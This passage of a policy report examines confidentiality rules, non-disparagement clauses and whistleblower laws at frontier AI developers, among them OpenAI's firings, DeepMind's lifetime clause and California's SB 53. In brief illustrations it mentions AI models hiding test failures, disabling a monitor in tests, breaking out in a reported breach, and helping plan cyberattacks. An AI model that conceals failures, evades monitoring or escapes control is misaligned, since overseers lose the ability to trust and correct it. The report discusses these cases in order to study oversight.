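A company can limit this kind of permission by recipient, subject, channel and date. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days of access after the breach. An employee might therefore have been allowed to send a Redwood researcher the attack logs during those days, but not a new model's design a month later. An employee could also send a permitted document to a permitted recipient through an unapproved app. To an outsider, all of these disclosures look like a safety researcher talking to a trusted expert.

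Who grants the permission also matters. Written consent from a named officer is the clearest form. Balesni says he had a less formal kind, an understanding that senior people supported his work. American law gives weight to such understandings through the doctrine of implied authority, which lets an employee do what an assigned task reasonably requires, judged partly by what the employer has accepted in the past. The letter's appeal to the company's "norms" is close to an implied authority argument.

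A contract may require written consent for disclosure, and may add that tolerating one breach does not excuse the next. More importantly, an employer can fire at-will staff without first proving a breach, so when the rules are unwritten, employees bear nearly all the risk of misjudging what they may disclose.

That risk also grows with the amount of contact. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the company will later object to any given conversation, even when the researcher is careful. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one objection after 50 conversations is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The numbers are invented, but people whose job is to work with evaluators will have far more than 50 conversations.

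OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says that policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time". Both may be true, because a company can have clear general rules about email and messaging apps but no settled procedure for a kind of investigation it has never run before.

In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that the complaints against Aschenbrenner included conversations with a think tank and a friend about his view that advanced AI would become a government project. Aschenbrenner said that such discussions were normal at OpenAI, and several dozen former colleagues agreed. His case differs because the reported topic was an opinion about policy, which is much harder to call a company secret than a model's design. Still, twice in about two years, former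 OpenAI staff have said that the company fired someone for conduct colleagues considered normal. Whoever was right about the facts, OpenAI had reason to write the rules down after the first dispute.

In a simple, workable procedure, the company would name the person who approves disclosures, list what each evaluator may receive, and provide a channel that keeps a record. The record would help honest employees at least as much as the company, because they could show what they had sent. Anthropic has agreed to let its employees talk to METR about its hacking incidents, but someone still has to decide what that permission does not cover.

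### How strictly to enforce the rules

The best argument for strict enforcement is security, because frontier developers hold designs and model weights that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position can't easily tell a well-meaning leak from a hostile one, particularly if the messages delete themselves.

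Security justifies strict rules about channels and records, but those rules don't need to be vague. A researcher who knows which app to use is less of a danger than one who has to guess. Breaches also don't all deserve the same penalty. Opening the wrong email and reporting it within minutes, if that is what happened, is much less serious than bugging a meeting room.

Competition and trade secret law are also reasons to be strict. Outside experts may work with several competing developers, as METR does. A company that lets its staff discuss designs informally may also weaken its later claim that it took reasonable measures to protect them. Contracts with evaluators can address much of this, but not informal conversations that fall outside their terms.

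In the October 9 statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". The company has a point, because executives who expect leaks will share less with their own staff, and safety researchers will see less of what they are supposed to check. But staff also need to be able to trust the company. If they see colleagues escorted out without a written explanation, they may start to share less too, including with their managers.

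The letter describes this chilling effect, saying that former colleagues have become afraid to do things that were a normal part of the job a week earlier. Wang put it more bluntly: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah add that the firings came soon after OpenAI had promised more openness. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed giving evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later, its president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came within days.

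The evidence that employees are afraid to speak out is thin so far. It comes from the dismissed researchers and from advocates who help AI whistleblowers, and this fear is difficult to measure because people who are afraid to speak don't come forward. In an internal memo responding for OpenAI, an unnamed research leader said the company does not fire people for raising concerns. NPR reports that the leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

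Internal channels for worried employees, which OpenAI could also cite in its defense, have a mixed record. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites *The New York Times*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees used the channel their contracts allowed without success.

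The hardest cases are those in which the safety concern is also the commercial secret, such as a new architecture that makes a model harder to monitor. Outside experts can hardly judge the danger without knowing something about the design, which is what the developer has most reason to protect. Bullock, the legal-policy specialist quoted by Nolan, thinks that disclosures to private safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, though he withheld judgement on whether the firings were right. He has a point, because a private group answers to nobody in particular and anyone can call an organisation a safety group. But if the law lets companies decide on these disclosures, they should say in advance which ones they permit.

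OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss three former employees in public, such as their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Those reasons don't explain why, by Korbak's account, it gave him nothing in writing. It could also publish the rule for everyone else without mentioning the three.

### Questions from Congress

In a September 9 letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) had already objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' behaviour.

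After the firings, Representative Greg Casar promised to demand an explanation. On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. In the letter, the lawmakers call the three "apparent whistleblowers", which is not a legal finding.

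A letter like this is a request, because congressional committees can issue subpoenas but individual members cannot. OpenAI was therefore free to decline, and the letter does not trigger the "compelled by law" exception in an employee's contract. An employee who decided to answer Casar's questions personally would have to rely on whistleblower law.

The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The promise would need to define "safety information." If the term includes any fact that bears on a model's risks, it covers the architecture of the newest models, which OpenAI would never agree to let staff share freely. But the promise would do little for someone in Korbak's or Balesni's position if the definition excludes everything the company calls sensitive.

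## Non-disparagement clauses

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that bars someone from criticising a company, even on the basis of public facts. An employee bound by one can break her contract without revealing any company secrets. Some companies put the clause in the employment contract, while others include it in the papers that a departing employee signs in exchange for severance pay.

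True statements are normally safe under defamation law, but a non-disparagement clause usually makes no exception for them. The clause often covers the company's executives and products too.

### Criticism and secrets

Suppose the engineer who has the file on the three hidden failures has signed both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause.

| What she says in public | Breaks confidentiality? | Breaks the non-disparagement clause? |
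|---|---|---|
| "The safety framework on our website is too weak to trust." | No | Yes |
| "Our next model finished training in June." | Yes | No |
| "Our new model hid its failures in 3 of 100 runs, and managers shrugged." | Yes | Yes |
| "Our latest system card is out today." | No | No |

The confidentiality agreement already lets the company act against the remarks about the training date and the hidden failures. The non-disparagement clause adds only the power to act against criticism that reveals nothing confidential, so the company can't easily defend the clause as a way to protect trade secrets or dangerous information.

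### Duration, secrecy and equity

A promise not to criticise a former employer is a modest restriction if it lasts a year, but a lifelong promise also covers products the company hasn't thought of yet. Someone who left in 2024 could not criticise a model released in 2034, even if she knew about it only from the newspapers.

Some agreements also forbid the signer to reveal that the agreement exists. If a former safety researcher never criticises the company, people may take her silence as mild reassurance, not knowing that she is barred from speaking. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to get around this by listing former OpenAI staff who might have signed such an agreement and removing those who reported that they hadn't. Since only people who hadn't signed were free to say so, staying silent was some evidence of having signed.

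Suppose that 40 of 100 former employees have signed a non-disparagement agreement, and none of them replies when asked whether they are free to speak. Of the other 60, 45 say they are free to speak and 15 never get round to answering. Then 40 of the 55 silent people have signed, so the chance that a silent person is under the agreement is about 73%, compared with 40% for the whole group. Anyone who treats silence as a sign of an agreement would also suspect the 15 who haven't signed but didn't answer.

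A company has far more leverage when it ties a non-disparagement clause to vested equity than when it ties one to severance. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. An employee who refuses to sign may therefore lose pay for work she has already done, whereas an employee who turns down severance only gives up extra money.

### OpenAI's exit papers

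In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, relying on press reports, explained that the employment contract said only that departing staff had to sign a "general release" or lose their vested equity. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past grievances. Staff discovered only when they left that OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff by excluding them from the share sales it organised, which were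 generally their only way to sell their stakes because the company was private.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said his equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, at least 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, signed and later wrote that he did so only to keep his equity. Most people would probably have done the same rather than give up most of their savings for a right to criticize that they might never want to use.

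After Piper's report, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox, which had published the report, then released company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. The signed documents make ignorance a poor excuse, though they don't prove that he lied, because chief executives sometimes sign things without reading them closely.

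About a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already agreed to it, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI had some reason for this exception, since it would otherwise have stayed bound by its own promise and got nothing in return. But the people able to negotiate a mutual clause were probably senior and may know more than most.

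*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* also notes that Beth Barnes, one of METR's leaders, reported her recent release from a promise not to criticise OpenAI, whose models METR had tested. Readers of METR's work on OpenAI would have wanted to know about the promise, but OpenAI's secrecy term would have stopped her from telling them.

### Anthropic's severance terms

In June 2024, current and former staff of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for an end to such clauses. Soon afterwards, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that private information made him confident that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret.

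Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

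Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused to sign lost only the severance. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka claimed that the agreements had required secrecy, which, if true, makes "unclear" an understatement. Outsiders couldn't check this claim because the contracts were private and the signers had good reason to stay quiet until McCandlish's statement.

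The promise not to enforce the agreements was also limited to safety concerns. A former employee could rely on it to warn about a model's behaviour, but would have had to guess whether it covered a complaint that the company was too close to its investors or an objection to a military customer. Releasing former employees from the whole clause would have removed that uncertainty.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

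Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She resigned on October 20, 2026 over Google's military contracts with the US and Israel. Biddle (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that her reasons differed from those of the many AI researchers who had quit because they feared AI might one day turn against humanity. The press had already reported the contracts, so she could criticise them without revealing a secret.

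She was still taking a legal risk. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). She also made her employment contract public, as Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, describes an internal discussion among dozens of staff. Some criticised the clause openly, while others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

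Steinhorn describes the clause as a lifelong ban on sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. The contract that the *Post* examined set no end date for the obligation. Google has not disclosed how many people signed one. Liguori told Steinhorn that, based on her research, no other frontier developer had such a restrictive clause. That is plausible now that OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped theirs, though Liguori is unlikely to have seen every contract in the industry.

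DeepMind's non-disparagement clause seems to have lacked OpenAI's threat to vested equity. OpenAI presented its clause to staff when they left, whereas many at DeepMind had to accept theirs to get the job, before they could have known from the inside what they were agreeing not to criticise.

In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google also said it had removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts remained unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reports that by December 1 the company was considering amending those too.

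New hires may criticise Google after they leave, but longer-serving employees have only an executive's assurance that they may do the same. Both groups apparently still have to avoid public criticism while they work there, because the change affected only the period after employment.

The executive's word has some legal weight. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, English courts can stop a company from going back on a promise not to use a contractual right, if someone has relied on that promise. But the company can often revive the right for the future by giving reasonable notice, and a former employee who has to argue the point in court is already in trouble. Staff are right to ask Google to delete the clause, because if the company never means to use it, deleting it would require almost nothing beyond the paperwork.

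Press coverage has sometimes confused the non-disparagement clause with the duty of confidentiality. For example, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that the staff want Google to remove "the NDA". Removing the non-disparagement clause would leave their confidentiality obligations intact.

### Do the clauses suppress warnings?

Critics argue that staff see dangers that outsiders can't, and that non-disparagement clauses stop some staff from warning the public. The public loses something only if the same warning wouldn't reach it another way.

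Staff see more than outsiders do. One anonymous DeepMind employee, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, said that the public "deserves to know" and that staff speaking out was often the only way people learned of harms. Spider's Web fairly cautions that employees who criticise their company can misjudge a risk or lack context, but that is a better reason for the company to answer them than to silence them.

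It is less clear how much they could say without the clause, because the most useful warnings rest on unpublished tests, which confidentiality agreements would still cover. Kokotajlo said after his refusal that he was still not completely free to speak, because of the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. The engineer with the three hidden failures is in the same position. Without the non-disparagement clause, she could say, "I have seen how this company tests its models, and I don't trust it," but she still couldn't explain why.

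Such a statement is vague, but it tells outsiders that a person who has seen the evidence is worried, and a legislator might decide to call her as a witness. She may still stay silent for fear of harming her reputation, and changing the contract doesn't remove that fear. AI safety is a small field, and someone who publicly attacks one developer may worry about how the next one will read her job application.

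The evidence that the clause itself deters people comes mostly from those who spoke anyway. Liguori had been prepared for dismissal, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". The DeepMind staff who talked to the *Post* did so anonymously, for fear of consequences, though they still work there and may fear losing their jobs more than a lawsuit. Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes at length how he fought Google's Pentagon deal from inside the company. His openness is weak evidence about the clause's effect, because the reports of a lifetime ban concern British contracts and he seems to have worked in California. The known cases probably make the clause look weaker than it is, since they leave out anyone it silenced completely.

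The public learns less through other routes. Google points to its internal channels, which do not reach the public. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even by former employees, but not criticism in general. An anonymous source can talk to a journalist, but readers can't judge how much the person knew or whether they have a grudge. Liguori gave her name, published her contract, and obtained a concession from Google about two weeks later.

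On balance, the clause blocks a narrower kind of warning than the word "gag" suggests, namely a general judgement that someone with inside knowledge gives under their own name. But this is nearly the only public warning that staff can give without breaking their duty of secrecy, so a company that forbids both disparagement and disclosure leaves them very few ways to warn the public.

### A narrow clause in a severance deal

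Some non-disparagement clauses are reasonable. Suppose a manager and an employee have fallen out, each blames the other, and neither wants to spend two years in court. The company offers the employee six months' pay, and both sides agree not to disparage each other for a year. She can refuse without losing any equity, and the agreement's existence is not secret. The company might not offer the money without her promise, because it is paying to end the dispute. It may also be unable to defend itself against her criticism without revealing private facts about her or her colleagues. If the law banned such agreements, some departing employees would receive less money and end up in a lawsuit.

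That is a reasonable bargain between employer and employee. When the employer is a frontier developer, however, the agreement may harm the public, which has no say in the negotiation. The company also has the most reason to pay for the silence of the people who know the most. Employees are not always very free to refuse. Someone who has just lost her job may need the money for rent, or may have to find another employer quickly to keep her visa.

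Drafters could address much of this by exempting statements about safety, but personal disputes and safety disputes overlap. "My manager ignored my report about the model" is both an attack on a manager and a warning, and a workable exemption would have to cover it. A severance clause seems tolerable if it has such an exemption, a fixed end date and no secrecy. A lifelong ban as a condition of being hired seems much harder to justify.

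### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

A court might well refuse to enforce some of these clauses. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had not seen OpenAI's contracts, thought, with two caveats, that the company's clause was completely unenforceable. Contract law generally doesn't let one side surprise the other with new terms or add them without giving something in return. Nobody who agreed to sign a "general release" would have expected it to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

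Before any court has ruled on the clause, a former employee has to decide whether to speak. Suppose she has $1.7 million in equity at stake and is 95% sure that a judge would throw the clause out. Speaking still carries an expected loss of $85,000, before legal fees. In England, the losing side usually also has to pay much of the winner's legal costs. She bears the risk herself while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so keeping quiet is a sensible choice for her even if the clause is almost certainly void.

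She may also not know that it is void. One signatory who commented on the *Canaries* post cited legal advice received well after signing. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, because people who can't mention an agreement can't easily discuss it with others who signed.

Better evidence comes from other kinds of contract. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara studied survey data on about 11,500 American workers. Those who had signed noncompete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival, were less likely to leave for a competitor, even in states whose courts don't enforce such clauses. Employers that use noncompetes may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, so this doesn't prove that the clauses caused the difference. But the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin found a similar effect in an experiment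 with tenants. Those who read an unenforceable term in a lease were much more likely to accept costs that the law puts on the landlord.

Neither study was about criticising an employer, and AI researchers can afford better legal advice than most tenants, but they also have more to lose. The US National Labor Relations Board accepted the general point in *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a case about a Michigan hospital. It ruled that an employer can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with a broad non-disparagement clause, because the offer itself tends to discourage workers from using their rights. The ruling doesn't protect supervisors, and later boards can reverse it.

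One DeepMind employee told the *Post* that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google may not have intended that, since companies often copy old contract terms without thinking about them, but the effect on a nervous employee is the same. Liguori told an interviewer, in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), that employees should distinguish "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". She found the real ones by taking the risk. A company that doesn't intend to sue could spare others that risk by sending a written release to everyone who signed the clause.

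## Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection laws forbid punishing a person for reporting certain matters to certain recipients. They can override a confidentiality agreement or a non-disparagement clause, but only for reports that the statute covers. An employee who reports on a different subject or to a different recipient is still bound by her contract, which favours the company.

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated one industry at a time, for example for railway workers and food company staff, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). It has not yet passed such a law for AI. In *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) describe staff who have to rely on patchy state laws or try to present a safety problem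 as a securities problem.

Whether a law helps someone depends on who it covers, what they may report and to whom, and what remedy they have if the company punishes them anyway.

| Law | Who is covered | Subject | Recipient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's employee provisions (in force since January 2026) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees |
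| California's general law (in force) | All employees | A violation of any law or regulation | Any government agency, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees |
| Federal trade secret immunity (in force since 2016) | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade secret claims, but not from dismissal |
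| Federal securities rule (in force since 2011) | Any individual | A possible violation of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Fines for the company; people who report to the SEC can also sue over retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI, a mishandled danger, or a security weakness that could lead to theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
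| EU whistleblower directive (applied to the AI Act since August 2026) | Employees, contractors, suppliers | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | Set by each member state |

### California's two laws

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the state's general whistleblower law matters most in practice. Under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, an employer may not have a policy that prevents staff from reporting violations to the government, to a manager, or to a colleague who can investigate, and may not retaliate against staff who make such reports. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law, so they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

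The general law has two weaknesses for AI staff. It doesn't protect people who report dangers that are legal. It also doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for disclosing trade secrets. An engineer who attached a training method to her report would therefore give the company an argument for dismissing her.

California (2025) added SB 53's employee provisions to its Labor Code as section 1107.1. They apply only to frontier developers. A covered employee may report that her developer has violated SB 53. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The developer may not use a contract to prevent her from making either report.

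Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must show the reports and responses to officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused in a report is not shown that report or the response to it.

If the company punishes a whistleblower and she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to her report. She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and the judge must consider how the punishment might discourage her colleagues from reporting.

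The burden of proof matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped her, because child-safety problems are unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk. California's general law has the same burden of proof, but it would have protected her only if she had reported a suspected violation.

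The engineer with the file on three hidden failures would face a similar problem. SB 53 probably covers her if she tests models for deception, but three hidden failures in 100 runs of a difficult task hardly amount to a danger to more than 50 people. Her best argument would be that the company violated SB 53 by leaving out results it had promised in its safety framework to publish, so her protection would depend on how much the company had chosen to promise.

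### Did late amendments weaken SB 53?

Critics think the employee provisions lost much of their value before becoming law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An early version covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, which the Institute for Law & AI called "close to ideal". An analysis for the California State Assembly also described protection for contractors. The final text protects only a "covered employee", defined in California *Labor Code section 1107* as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

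The definition leaves out a contractor who reviews transcripts and a product engineer who happens to find an alarming test result. It doesn't mention former employees. It is also vague enough that someone whose job is only partly about safety has to guess whether she qualifies before she speaks. The developer must notify covered employees of their rights, so a company that has sent her the notice every year would have trouble arguing later that she wasn't covered.

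SB 53 explicitly preserves the general whistleblower statute for employees its own protections don't cover. If a recruiter learns that her company has broken its own safety framework, that statute still protects her when she reports the violation to the attorney general, but not when she reports a danger that involves no violation.

Other changes made the law stronger. The final version covers risks to more than 50 people, down from more than 100 in the early version. The early version banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing, but the Institute for Law & AI warned that this wording probably wouldn't cover an individual confidentiality agreement. The final version adds "contract" to that list and also bans contracts that prevent reports protected by the general law.

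"Illusion" therefore seems too harsh a word for the protection ordinary employees got, but contractors have good reason to complain. Companies use them to test models and review outputs, so some will see worrying behaviour before any permanent employee does.

### Federal immunity and the securities rule

Federal law protects a person from trade secret lawsuits for sharing a company's secrets in confidence with a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing her. Its most practical benefit may be that an employee who suspects a violation can show the material to her own lawyer before deciding what to do.

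The securities rule, by contrast, restricts the company's contracts. It bars anyone from impeding a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing staff to give up SEC whistleblower rewards.

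In July 2024, the press reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and it had already begun to remove the harshest terms from its exit papers. If the agreements did require consent, staff had to alert the company before they could report it to the government.

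*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, shared among 444 people, for an average of about $5 million each. An AI researcher can use this system only if the safety problem is also a securities problem. Reporting that a company lied to investors about a dangerous model might qualify, but reporting that it took a reckless risk without deceiving investors probably wouldn't.

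Staff of listed companies, such as Google's parent, Alphabet, have some additional protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, may cover them if they report securities or shareholder fraud.

### The bill in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would cover far more people and subjects than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

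A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights, and a company couldn't force them into private arbitration first.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and others. Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) gives the companies' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, recorded no further action in the year after the bill was referred to committee in May 2025.

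Its best chance of becoming law is now the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Coons proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to that bill in June 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed a version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had, so the protections were still a proposal (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

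Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its wording, the draft could override SB 53's employee provisions.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to speak out, backs the whistleblower bill but wants changes to it. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) calls for removing the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because the bill doesn't define it. Suppose an employee warns her manager about a danger and the company sets up a working group the next day. To be sure of protection, she may need evidence both that the danger is real and that the working group is inadequate. The phrase does give companies credit for fixing problems, but a regulator could give that credit after reading her report.

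In its comparison of the bill with best practice, AIWI also notes that the bill covers only employees and contractors. Someone who tests a model as an employee of an outside organisation may not be covered. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would let staff report that a company has failed to follow its own safety procedures. California already allows this when the procedure is part of the published framework.

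The bill offers no rewards. Whether it should depends partly on why people come forward. Beri and Baker (2026) examined this question in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help policymakers design an AI whistleblower programme. A reward might matter less to a researcher with millions in equity than to a contractor on an hourly wage.

### The European rules

The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the article that does so. The EU began accepting reports before the protection took effect. The protection has applied to reports of AI Act breaches only since August 2, 2026, although the law firm Kinstellar notes that the directive already covered some related subjects, such as product safety and data protection.

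The AI Office runs an online tool that lets people who work with AI providers report anonymously and in any EU language. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists the deadlines: the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether the case is its responsibility, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. But each member state has to put it into national law, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the EU AI Act, not every state fully meets the directive's requirements. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably report to EU authorities, but she might find it very hard to challenge a dismissal in California under European law.

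### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws are designed for people who can name a broken rule. AI developers can take serious risks without breaking one, because legislators have written few rules about what a model may do.

In an example from Bullock and Arnold, a company's internal evaluation shows that its new model, with a little persuasion, can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results, and releases the model. An employee then confidentially reports the real results to a government agency. When Bullock and Arnold wrote this in mid-2025, it was doubtful that any law would have stopped the company from firing her.

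SB 53 has since improved her position, but perhaps not by enough. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report the misdescribed results as a violation if the risk counted as catastrophic. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the billion-dollar threshold. Unless the attacks threatened more than 50 people, or the company had broken a promise in its framework, the law would give her no added protection.

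Whether an employee is protected can also depend on the type of harm. The Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical model that gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. SB 53's list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so an employee who reported such a model might have no protection, however many people it endangered.

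Some existing laws are broader. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York's general law also covers dangers. A similar standard has long protected US federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. They apply the same standard to the Hugging Face breach. An employee who had foreseen the breakout and warned the government could not have been sure of protection under current law, but the proposed federal bill would probably have covered her.

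People disagree about what is dangerous, so under a standard based on danger, an employee with an unusual theory might disclose secrets. Requiring the danger to be "specific" reduces this risk. "This model may one day turn on us" probably wouldn't qualify, but "This model disabled its monitor in four tests, and we are about to let it run our servers" might well. A false alarm also does limited damage when the only protected recipients are officials who can keep a secret.

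### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known case for broader protection is an open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes its central paragraphs, which contain an argument in four steps:

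1. AI companies hold important non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are.
2. They have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with civil society.
3. The public cannot rely on all of them to share it voluntarily.
4. Without effective government oversight, current and former staff are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them.

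The claim about non-public information has held up very well. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each disclosed troubling behaviour that outsiders could hardly have discovered from the finished product.

The claim about weak duties is still fair, but it needs updating because state laws have since created duties to publish and to report incidents. According to a state official, California's duties were too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach.

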